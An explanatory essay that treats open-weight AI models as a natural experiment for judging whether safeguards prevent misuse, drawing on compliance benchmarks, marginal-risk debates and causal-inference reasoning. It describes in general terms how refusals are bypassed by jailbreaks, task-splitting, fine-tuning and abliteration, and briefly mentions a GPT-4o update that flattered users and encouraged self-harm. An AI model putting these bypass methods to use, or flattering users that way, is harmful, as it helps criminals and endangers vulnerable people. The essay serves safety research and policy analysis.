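# Open-weight models as a natural experiment for whether safeguards prevent AI misuse

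## Open and closed models, and what their safeguards do

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people reach it only through a service, such as a chatbot or programming interface, which the developer can filter, log and switch off. Developers of both kinds usually try to keep their models from helping with crime and violence, and a safeguard is any measure with that aim. Most safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model, and a developer gives up that control by publishing the weights.

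A language model is a long calculation that turns one text into another. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers that determine how much each part of the input counts at each step. Developers set the weights by training, which means running vast amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad expert review of the field. But the result is a file, which costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can use all of the model's capabilities.

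Open-weight models are less open than open-source ones. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that many developers who publish weights withhold the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Some developers attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but these terms are hard to enforce once the weights are public. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes that the licence expressly prohibited.

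People have ordinary reasons to want the weights. A hospital or a law firm can run the model on its own machines without sending private data to anyone, researchers can study how it works inside, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt it. Open-weight models can also run with safeguards. Many people use them through a hosted service, often the developer's own, where the host can filter and log as the owner of a closed model would. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, can guard its own service, but that those protections disappear when someone runs the weights on other hardware.

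### The layers of safeguard

When someone asks a closed chatbot for help making a toxin, a filter, usually a smaller model, may first screen the request for dangerous subjects. If the request passes, it goes to the main model, which tends to decline because of refusal training. In this training, people rate sample answers, giving refusals high ratings when the request is harmful, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers then attack the model with known tricks and train it on its failures, which is called adversarial training. A second filter may check the answer before the user sees it.

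Other safeguards work over days or weeks. The developer can look for patterns across a user's conversations, since a harmful project may seem harmless one question at a time. It can ban the account and pass what it has learned to the police or other companies. It can also fix a weakness for every user at once, or take the model out of service.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the closed model Claude, publishes accounts of this work. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, with attention to how well it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's own report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations that the company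 disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas from hacking to fraud. The company writes that it used what it learned from each case to strengthen its safeguards.

None of these layers is reliable by itself. Users get round refusals by rewording a request, putting it into code or a rare language, or splitting a task into innocent-looking parts. These tricks are called jailbreaks, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions one crowd-sourced project that gathered more than 60,000 successful ones against leading models. FAR.AI, a non-profit group that tests AI security, found in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that some companies' defences were hardened while others could be broken quickly and cheaply. A developer can guard a closed model but may not do it well, so any comparison that assumes closed models are well guarded is flawed.

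### What remains once the weights are public

Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model, so a person who has downloaded the weights can leave them out. The developer also can't monitor or ban that person, because both depend on requests passing through its service. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains this in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and adds that the loss of these safeguards is permanent.

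A developer that releases a model's weights also gives up the power to withdraw the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Websites that host model files can delete them, which deters casual users, but copies on private machines remain.

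Refusal training survives release because its effects are stored in the model's weights, so a freshly downloaded model still declines many harmful requests. But anyone who has the weights can change them, generally in one of two ways. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. It is the normal way to adapt a model to legal drafting or medical notes, but it can also remove refusals, and sometimes weakens them unintentionally. Abliteration (a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration") means editing the weights directly to suppress the tendency to refuse, without retraining the model. An open-weight model that someone has altered so that it no longer refuses harmful requests is called an uncensored model. Thousands of them are in circulation, and the most thoroughly altered refuse almost nothing.

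Few researchers dispute that safeguards can be removed from open-weight models. A team led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and could modify every one to get past its protections, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that a Chinese open-weight model resisted jailbreaks better than some of its rivals, but warned that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it does on that test. Casper and colleagues expect even the best defences against tampering to do no more than make removal slow and expensive.

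*Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, notes that models stripped of their safeguards can perform measurably worse than the originals, and that the outcome of stripping the largest ones is uncertain. The largest models are also too big for any home computer. The article treats their size as only a logistical barrier, because someone with the right equipment could strip such a model and offer it to others as a service.

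Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, a safeguard that lasts better than refusal training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this prevented harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Filtering seems to work when developers remove a whole field of science and to fail when they target a narrow topic or a general habit such as rudeness. It may also remove useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind. Filtering complicates any comparison of guarded and unguarded models, because data on how people used a model that never learned virology would not show whether its developers had filtered the training data or the model simply lacked the ability.

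### Four explanations for the missing catastrophes

The most serious predictions about AI misuse concern biological weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that a malicious but otherwise average person could get the expertise they lack by renting a capable AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in June 2026 he and leading figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter on AI-derived bioweapons that asked for more safeguards. But no AI-enabled biological attack had taken place when Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reviewed the question in early 2026. AI has contributed to smaller harms, though. The tracker behind *Guardrails Under Test* lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which an AI system gave practical help, and these are linked to more than 70 deaths. There are four explanations for the absence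 of catastrophes.

Safeguards may have stopped them. Cases like the chikungunya request are the obvious evidence for this view, and they do show that safeguards blocked some people. It is harder to say whether this prevented any harm, because some of those people would have failed anyway and some may have gone elsewhere, which researchers call displacement. FAR.AI warns that people whom one model turns away could "shop around" for another.

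Alternatively, the models may have been too weak to cause severe harm. Under Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a developer has to show that its safeguards hold only if it cannot show that the model lacks this ability. Weakness is a good explanation for the earlier models. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) said that safeguards "might soon become load bearing", which implies that until then something else had been mainly responsible for preventing harm. In a trial that Transformer describes, the non-profit Active Site asked 153 novices to attempt five biology laboratory tasks, some with a leading language model from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Between 5% and 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and the model gave no significant advantage. But the explanation gets weaker as models improve. By December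 2025 OpenAI was describing one of its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices to do severe biological harm.

A third possibility is that the obstacles lie outside AI. A would-be attacker needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to deliver the weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo managed to make the nerve agent sarin, but in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway it released the liquid by puncturing plastic bags with umbrella tips. Fourteen people died, where a working aerosol might have killed hundreds or more. Willing people are scarce too. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five. "Most people don't want to do terrorism," the researcher David Manheim told Transformer. A commenter on *When is it important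 that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argued that there are plenty of ways to do great damage cheaply without a pathogen, and that terrorists have mostly not used those either. If this explanation is right, a better-informed chatbot changes little, with or without safeguards.

Finally, it may be too early to tell. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of catastrophe as evidence of safety while abilities are still rising fast. Greenblatt estimates that openly releasing models which significantly help amateurs make bioweapons would cause around 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. Most of those deaths would come from a small added chance, which he puts at somewhat more than 0.1% a year, of a lethal pandemic like COVID-19, which he takes to have killed about 30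 million people. He calls the estimate quite uncertain. But if the yearly chance were 0.1%, there would be about a 99% chance of no such pandemic in ten years, so a decade without one would be consistent with his estimate.

The four explanations can all be partly true, and their relative importance may have changed over time. Weak models could be the main explanation for 2023 and safeguards for 2026, with a shortage of willing attackers contributing throughout. Which explanation matters most still affects what should be done. If safeguards have been preventing misuse, removing them is dangerous now. If models have been too weak to help attackers, the danger will arrive with the next few generations. If the main obstacles are laboratory work and lack of motive, money spent on filters might do more good if it went to controlling dangerous materials.

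### Why open-weight models look like a test

The direct way to test whether safeguards prevent misuse would be to randomly give some people models with safeguards and others models without them, then compare the harm that results. Nobody will run that trial. When researchers can't run a trial, they look for a natural experiment, a difference in treatment that they did not assign but can analyse somewhat as if they had.

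The classic example of a natural experiment comes from London's cholera epidemic of 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same streets south of the Thames. One had recently moved its intake upstream, away from the city's sewage, while the other still drew sewage-polluted water. The physician John Snow counted deaths by water company. In the first seven weeks, he found 315 deaths per 10,000 houses with the dirtier supply and 37 per 10,000 with the cleaner one. Neighbours on the same street had similar incomes, air and habits, so the water was the likely cause of the difference.

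Open-weight models seem to offer a similar contrast, because guarded and unguarded models are available at the same time. Building a laboratory is equally hard for users of either kind, and if it is too early for a catastrophe with one, it is arguably too early with the other. The gap in capability has also narrowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so this year's open-weight models should allow whatever misuse the safeguards on last year's closed models prevented. If misuse rises as those models spread, safeguards were probably preventing some of it; if not, one of the other three explanations becomes more likely.

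Few of the households Snow studied had chosen their water company with cholera in mind, but people who run an uncensored model have usually sought one out. Many have lawful reasons. Police may use a modified model to simulate a terrorist attack, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), and a developer of software for removing refusals told NPR that he objects to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable. Others want an uncensored model because a closed service refused their requests. This self-selection can make unguarded models look more or less dangerous than they are, depending on who chooses them.

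## What the comparison would have to show

Besides attracting different users, open and closed models differ in what they can do and in how often they refuse, and a count of misuse reflects all of these differences at once. To separate them, it helps to write the count as a product:

successful misuse = ill-intentioned users × compliance rate × capability × follow-through

Ill-intentioned users are people who ask a model for help with something harmful, and the compliance rate is the share of their requests that the model answers. Capability here means the chance that the model is good enough for its answer to work, and follow-through is the chance that the user then goes ahead. If safeguards explain the missing catastrophes, a low compliance rate keeps the product of these quantities low. If the models are too weak, capability is low. If would-be attackers lack materials, skill or motive,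 follow-through or the number of ill-intentioned users is low. If it is too early to tell, none of these need be low, because the harm has had too little time to appear.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, used a similar breakdown for hacking. They multiplied the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage it does. They estimated these numbers for nine kinds of attack, first with little or no AI and then with a model that had a given score on two tests of hacking skill. Cybersecurity experts made the second set of estimates for one kind of attack, and language models playing the role of experts made them for the other eight. The AI of the time raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. All four factors contributed to the increase, and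 none was the main one. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures, but if the pattern is right, a test of ability measures only part of what changes when criminals get AI.

Criminals may also not use a capability that a model has. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) treats criminals' adoption of AI separately from what the models can do, and describes adoption as still low.

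The compliance rate depends on how many attempts a test allows and, for an open-weight model, on whether people use the original or an uncensored version. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a test with only one attempt would give a compliance rate of about 7% instead of 50%. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, one team can make an uncensored version for everyone, so how often the original refuses matters little to anyone willing to look for an altered copy.

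### A worked example

In an invented example, a closed model has 10,000 ill-intentioned users, answers 20% of their requests, and is capable enough that 10% of its answers work. An open-weight model has 1,000 such users, answers 75% of their requests, and is capable enough that 3% of its answers work. For simplicity, each user makes one request and acts on any answer they get.

| | Closed model with safeguards | Open-weight model | Closed model without safeguards |
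|---|---|---|---|
| Ill-intentioned users | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Compliance rate | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Capability | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Successes | 200 | 22.5 | 750 |

The closed model produces about nine times as much misuse as the open-weight one (200 successes versus 22.5), but only because it has ten times as many ill-intentioned users and more than three times the capability. If its developer removed the safeguards and compliance rose to 75%, it would produce 750 successes, so the safeguards prevent 550 of them, or 73%. This reduction can't be calculated from the two models' totals, and looking only at those totals would make the safeguards seem useless or worse.

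Dividing by the number of users does not by itself isolate the effect of safeguards. Santoro (2026) warns in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that the growing lists of AI incidents are hard to interpret without a denominator. In the example, the closed model has 2 successes per 100 ill-intentioned users and the open-weight model has 2.25, so they look about equally dangerous, because the closed model's lower compliance almost exactly offsets its greater capability. In practice nobody can count ill-intentioned users, so the denominator would probably be all users. If the closed model has ten million users and the open-weight model has 100,000, the rates are 20 and 225 successes per million, and the open-weight model looks about eleven times worse even though the effect of the safeguards has not changed.

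### Displacement

The safeguards in the example turn away 5,500 people whom the unguarded model would have answered. Some will give up and others will try elsewhere. If 2,400 switch to the open-weight model, they add 2,400 × 0.75 × 0.03 = 54 successes, and the safeguards prevent 496 cases of misuse instead of 550. If the open-weight model were as capable as the closed one, the same 2,400 people would add 180 successes, and the safeguards would prevent 370 cases.

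The open-weight model's capability limits how much displacement can matter. Even if all 5,500 switched to the weaker model, they would add only about 124 successes, and the safeguards would still prevent about 426. With an equally capable model, they would add more than 400, and the safeguards would prevent fewer than 140. So safeguards on the best closed models prevent less misuse as open-weight models catch up.

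How many people switch is an empirical question, and probably not everyone will. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) ask when a company could drop its safeguards without raising total misuse because an equally capable, less guarded model already exists. Bad actors would have to know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions hold. Moving from a closed service to an open-weight model can be hard, since running one may take a lot of computing power. The two models may also have complementary strengths, so someone could use the closed model for the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a project and the open-weight one for the openly harmful parts. Some successes would then depend on both models, and a formula that treats each model separately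 would miss them.

Displacement also breaks an assumption behind most causal comparisons. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls it "no interference", meaning that what happens to one unit does not depend on the treatment of others. Snow's households came close to meeting this condition, because supplying clean water to one house did not make the water next door dirtier. But safeguards on a closed model send some of its users to open-weight models. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, mentions an experiment that gives better nets to a random sample of fishermen. If everyone fishes the same waters, the fish caught in the new nets are no longer there for the others to catch. The difference between the two groups then exaggerates how much better nets would help the whole village.

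A comparison of AI models can go wrong in the same way. With 2,400 displaced users, the open-weight model's total rises from 22.5 to 76.5 cases. This makes it look more dangerous and the closed model's safeguards look better, but the safeguards moved the extra 54 cases to the open-weight model instead of preventing them.

*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) explains why this is hard to correct. Researchers see the outcome of only one pattern of treatment, so with interference they typically cannot estimate an effect without further assumptions. For AI, that pattern is guarded closed models existing alongside unguarded open-weight ones. Researchers might assume, for example, that how many people switch depends only on how strict the closed models are and how capable the best open-weight model is. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) reviews another approach, comparing whole groups,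 for cases where people affect others in their own group but nobody outside it. Countries would be the natural groups here, but model files cross borders too easily.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* also requires that a treatment come in only one version. "Safeguards" can mean refusal training alone or a full set of filters, monitoring and bans, so an average over all closed models may not describe any of them well.

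### Misuse of one model and misuse in total

Reducing misuse of the model that has safeguards is different from reducing misuse overall. In the example, safeguards prevent 550 of the closed model's 750 cases, but only 496 of 772.5, or 64%, when both models are counted. If the open-weight model were as capable as the closed one, safeguards would prevent 370 of the 825 total cases that would occur without them, or 45%. A company can judge whether its filters work from the figure for its own model, but a government considering whether to require filters needs the total.

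*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* models in detail how safeguards change the risk from a single AI assistant. It compares a world without the assistant, one with an unguarded version and one with a guarded version. In each, the risk is the number of attempts per year, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success given how long people are willing to keep trying. The safeguards slow attackers down. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can get ten a day from the unguarded assistant. After ten days the novice has some chance of success. If getting past the safeguards takes another 20 days in all, the novice reaches the same chance only on day 30, and people who would have given up before then never reach it. To estimate the delay, the developer pays testers to break the safeguards and records how long they take.

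The model assumes that the number of attempts is fixed, and that novices make the same requests of the guarded assistant as they would of an unguarded one, only more slowly. It also assumes that nobody switches to another AI model, so it can only describe misuse of the assistant itself. Open-weight models would enter the comparison by changing the risk in a world without the assistant. If a capable one is already available, that risk is already high, and the new assistant may add little to it even without safeguards.

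### Marginal risk

Researchers call this added amount marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined it for open-weight models as the extent to which they increase misuse beyond what closed models, or older technology such as web search, already allow. They proposed a framework of six steps for studying any kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
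2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Show what open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The team applied the framework to seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to child sexual abuse material, and judged six of them incomplete. The study on biological weapons, for example, had found that an open language model could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but the same information was publicly available online. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the incomplete studies could not, by themselves, show that open-weight models had made the world more dangerous, though they did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

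They also worked through two cases, with different results. They judged the marginal risk of automated searches for software vulnerabilities to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws. A closed developer would also struggle to tell a malicious search from a legitimate one. When harmful requests look innocent, a guarded model will answer most of them too. Open and closed models will then show similar compliance on these requests, however well the safeguards work on more obvious ones.

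The team found a considerable marginal risk of people making sexual images of real people without their consent. Users can fine-tune an open-weight image model to depict a particular person, many such models run on a phone or laptop, and the developer's restrictions are easy to bypass.

The judgement on cybersecurity needs revisiting. It dates from February 2024, when Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated these searches with open-weight models. By December 2025, Murray and colleagues could cite real cases in which AI had meaningfully helped attackers, although help from AI in general is not evidence that open-weight models add more than closed ones.

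Critics of marginal risk object mainly to the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that includes the most dangerous models already available. Under the second baseline, every new model can look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% would together multiply it by 2.6. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep". It also notes that a fixed baseline could hold back careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review whether the accumulated change calls for a different threshold.

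OpenAI's release of gpt-oss illustrates the problem. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed OpenAI model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Other open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models and released it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this standard shifts over time and that OpenAI applied it without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

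The incentives get worse when companies measure themselves against each other. Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers refer to competitors' models in their safety policies, explicitly or by implication. OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves to relax their safeguards if another company releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones, though OpenAI says it would still be more protective than that company. Even so, the least responsible developer could set the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

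The forum post *marginal risk is bs* rejects the concept of marginal risk altogether. Its author compares AI developers to a badly secured virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and regards marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. One reader commented that people at AI companies believe their own work improves the odds of a good future. The author answered that the post was criticizing the concept's official standing in policy, whatever individuals' reasons might be.

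If any one developer could cause a disaster alone, each developer's marginal risk can be small even when disaster is very likely. For example, if three developers each had an independent 80% chance of causing it, the total chance would be 99.2%, and removing one developer would lower it only to 96%. Another argument in the comments is that the marginal risk from one leading developer should be at least a tenth of the total, because there are only three to ten of them. That works if the risks add up, but not in this case. Williams and colleagues make a related point about a worker who gets a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Removing any one mine would not have prevented the disease, but some courts would hold all five liable.

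These are good objections to using marginal risk to justify releasing a model or weakening its safeguards, but they are much weaker objections to using it as a measurement. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that their framework cannot settle release decisions, because it does not weigh the benefits of openness or cover unforeseen dangers. To find out whether safeguards prevent misuse, researchers have to compare what happens with and without them, and they cannot use the total level of risk instead. They also need to state their baseline, which Zhang notes is often hard to establish. Zhang also wants them to specify the attacker's skill, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time, since a lone novice and a well-funded group will not get the same help from the same model.

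### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for the missing catastrophes lead to different expectations about guarded and unguarded models.

| Explanation | Guarded closed models | Unguarded open-weight models | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards prevent misuse | Little misuse, except by people who get past the safeguards | More misuse per ill-intentioned user than with an equally capable closed model | Equally capable open-weight models spread, and misuse of them stays as rare as misuse of closed ones |
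| Models are too weak | Little misuse, even by people who get past the safeguards, until ability reaches some threshold | Little misuse until they reach the same threshold, which happens later | Unguarded models pass the threshold and misuse does not rise |
| The main obstacles lie outside AI | Little severe misuse, however capable the model | Little severe misuse, however capable the model | Severe misuse rises once capable models appear, though materials and laboratory skills are no easier to get |
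| It is too early to tell | Few cases so far, and more later | Few cases so far, and more later | Capable models have been available for years and the cases still do not come |

While open-weight models remain below the threshold, all four explanations predict little misuse of them. A lack of cases is therefore evidence against the safeguards explanation only if the models were capable enough to help and people had had time to use them. Widespread misuse of an open-weight model would show that it was capable enough and that some people were willing to misuse it. Researchers would still need to compare it with a guarded model of similar ability to show that safeguards would have prevented the misuse.

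The answer may also differ between harms. Making a fake nude picture of a classmate takes only a photograph and a laptop, so little besides safeguards prevents it. Evidence about images can show that safeguards matter when other obstacles are small, but it is little help in judging how much they matter for biological attacks, where those obstacles are large. These predictions are also all about actual misuse, while researchers see only the misuse that gets recorded. That share is probably smaller for open-weight models because no developer monitors them.

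### Better comparisons

The lag-matched test removes the effect of capability by comparing an open-weight model with a closed model of the same ability, usually an older one. In the worked example, an open-weight model with a capability of 0.10 would produce 75 successes from its 1,000 ill-intentioned users, or 7.5 per 100, against 2 per 100 for the closed model. The ratio between these rates, 3.75, equals the ratio of the two models' compliance rates. With real data, researchers would have to estimate how many users were ill-intentioned and assume that both groups were equally likely to follow through. They would also be comparing different years, and defences or criminal habits may have changed in between.

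A before-and-after comparison measures total misuse before and after a capable open-weight model is released, which has the advantage of including displacement. In the example, if the open-weight model's own 1,000 ill-intentioned users would otherwise have had no AI, its release raises the total from 200 to 276.5. The increase of 76.5 is the marginal risk of the release, which is different from the number of cases that the closed model's safeguards prevent (496).

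It is hard in this design to decide when "after" begins. *Outcome-Triggered Treatment Timing and Spurious Event-Study Dynamics* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) identifies a dating mistake in a study of whether scientists write more papers once they adopt language models. The study dated adoption to the first month in which a detector flagged at least one of a scientist's abstracts. But a scientist who submits more papers in a month has more chances of a flag. If a detector flagged 5% of abstracts at random, the chance of at least one flag would be 5% with one paper and 23% with five. The supposed adoption months are therefore unusually productive, and output can appear to rise afterwards even if the flags are unrelated to real adoption.

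Anyone who assumes that a criminal group began using an uncensored model at its first attack with signs of AI risks the same error, because busier groups leave more traces. The day the developer published the weights is a safer starting point, since the criminals did not choose it.

The cleanest design compares misuse of one model before and after its safeguards change, as when xAI restricted image editing by its chatbot, Grok. The model's capability stays the same, and so, at first, do most of its users. If misuse of the closed model in the example fell from 750 cases to 200 after its developer added safeguards, the safeguards would be the likely cause. But developers often tighten safeguards after a surge of abuse, which might have died down anyway, so researchers should also track a similar model whose safeguards did not change. They should track open-weight models over the same period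 too, or they will count the 54 cases displaced to those models as prevented.

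## Tests of what models agree to do with and without safeguards

The compliance rate is the easiest part of the misuse formula to measure, because researchers can write the harmful requests themselves and count how many a model answers. They don't have to find criminals or trace crimes back to a model. Every model gets the same requests, so self-selection can't distort the result.

### Ordinary models and uncensored ones

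Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tested 20 uncensored models and five unmodified open-weight models. The uncensored models came from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. They belonged to the main model families, and all could run on high-end consumer hardware. Sokhansanj gave each model 50 requests, such as writing a phishing script aimed at elderly people or designing a hiring algorithm that penalises Uyghur applicants. He avoided published sets of test requests because people who make uncensored models may have trained their models on them. Nearly all the requests were direct, with no trick to get round a refusal.

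OpenAI's GPT-5 graded the answers. Partial and full answers both counted as compliance, while nonsense and errors counted as refusals. Sokhansanj graded 300 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on whether the model had complied in 99.7% of them.

The original models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the uncensored ones with 80.0%. One of the originals, a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, complied with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%. The most compliant uncensored model answered almost every request. Larger uncensored models were not consistently more compliant than smaller ones.

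These averages cover 50 very different requests. More than a quarter of the requests concern Chinese rules, and one is for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which few people outside China would call misuse. The original models already answered a fair number of the requests about social stability. On the requests for harmful instructions, which include the phishing script, compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. So safeguards made more difference to plainly criminal requests than they did on average.

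Only a few of the 20 uncensored models were derived from the five models they were compared with. The two groups therefore differ in family, age and size as well as in safeguards, which weakens the comparison.

Uncensored models had even higher compliance rates in the July 2026 pilot of Tech Against Terrorism's Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. The organisation, which works against terrorists' use of technology, graded nearly 2,500 answers from 23 open-weight models and four closed ones. The requests covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse it had listed, and each request was a single question with no follow-up or jailbreak. Two of the open-weight models were uncensored versions that third parties had made and posted online, and these complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

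Across all 27 models, about a third of the answers gave help beyond what an ordinary web search would return. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but gave the content anyway, so checking only for a warning would have counted these answers as refusals.

The benchmark also varied the stated reason for each request but kept the technical content the same. Models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. Terrorists can lie about their reasons, so the 42% figure is probably the better guide to how often a model with safeguards would help them.

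### Help with fraud

A compliance rate can count a vague answer the same as a useful one. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute graded how much the answers would help a criminal. They tested 14 language models on romance scams, identity theft, and the impersonation of a chief executive to trick staff into sending money. Two of the models were uncensored, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

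Each test was a conversation of 12 fixed prompts that followed a crime from planning to avoiding detection and finding more victims. Some conversations stated the criminal purpose, and others hid it behind an innocent one, such as preparing a talk on security. The team varied the supposed criminal too, from a loner without technical skills to an organised group, and added some simple jailbreaks. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios and helped to write two scales from 1 to 6:

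- On the scale for actionability, 1 is a refusal, 2 is generic information, and 4 is material that a criminal could use immediately.
- On the scale for information access, 2 is about what a basic web search would provide, and 4 is detailed guidance that includes how to fix problems.

Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded more than 20,000 answers. Of these, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 on actionability and 67.5% scored 1 or 2 on information access. Across all answers, 5.6% contained material ready for use, compared with 22.5% of those from the two uncensored models.

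The gap in information access was much smaller. Across all models, 7.5% of answers scored 4 or more, compared with 10.7% for the uncensored models. One likely reason is that refusal training determines whether a model will write a scam message, but removing it can't add knowledge that a small model lacks. When the prompts sounded innocent, a larger Mistral model that had not been uncensored had a higher predicted score for information (3.11) than the uncensored Llama model (2.85).

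Mai and colleagues conclude that current models give criminals little help unless someone works hard to get around the safeguards. This conclusion depends partly on which models they chose. More than half of the set-ups they tested used Anthropic's models, and one of these had the lowest predicted actionability score. The overall averages also include the uncensored models, so the guarded ones did slightly better than the 5.6% average. But the simple jailbreaks made no measurable difference, and the team expects that more sophisticated ones would have produced more help.

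The study also did not test the original versions of the two uncensored models, so it can't show how much of their helpfulness came from removing the safeguards. The team did not have a comparison group do the same tasks with a search engine, so it relied on experts to judge what a search would find.

### The same model before and after

Testing the same model before and after its refusals are removed avoids comparing mismatched groups. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) did this for a lawful purpose. Courts need accurate translations and summaries of criminal material, but ordinary models sometimes refuse such work or tone down the content. Graders found toned-down content in 12.3% of the original model's summaries and in 3.7% after its refusals were removed through abliteration. The modified model also no longer refused any harmless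 requests. But the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test, rose from 14.5% to 55.5%.

This comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards only if abliteration doesn't change the model's abilities. If the edited model were also much less capable, its extra answers might be useless. Scores on three general tests moved by at most one point, and translation quality fell by less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But the score fell by 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

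*Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) tested six models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 general-knowledge questions before and after refusal removal. The largest change was a fall from 74.7% to 72.6%, and four of the six models scored slightly higher after removal. Random edits of the same kind changed the scores about as little. Sokhansanj found that 3.2% of the uncensored models' answers were errors or nonsense, compared with none of the original models' answers.

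Removing safeguards can do far more damage if nobody limits it. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the methods and numbers behind the University of Waterloo's announcement about 21 open-weight models. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. The team tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 trials for each kind. It then picked the version that gave the most harmful answers among those that had lost no more than a tenth of their score on a test of knowledge and reasoning.

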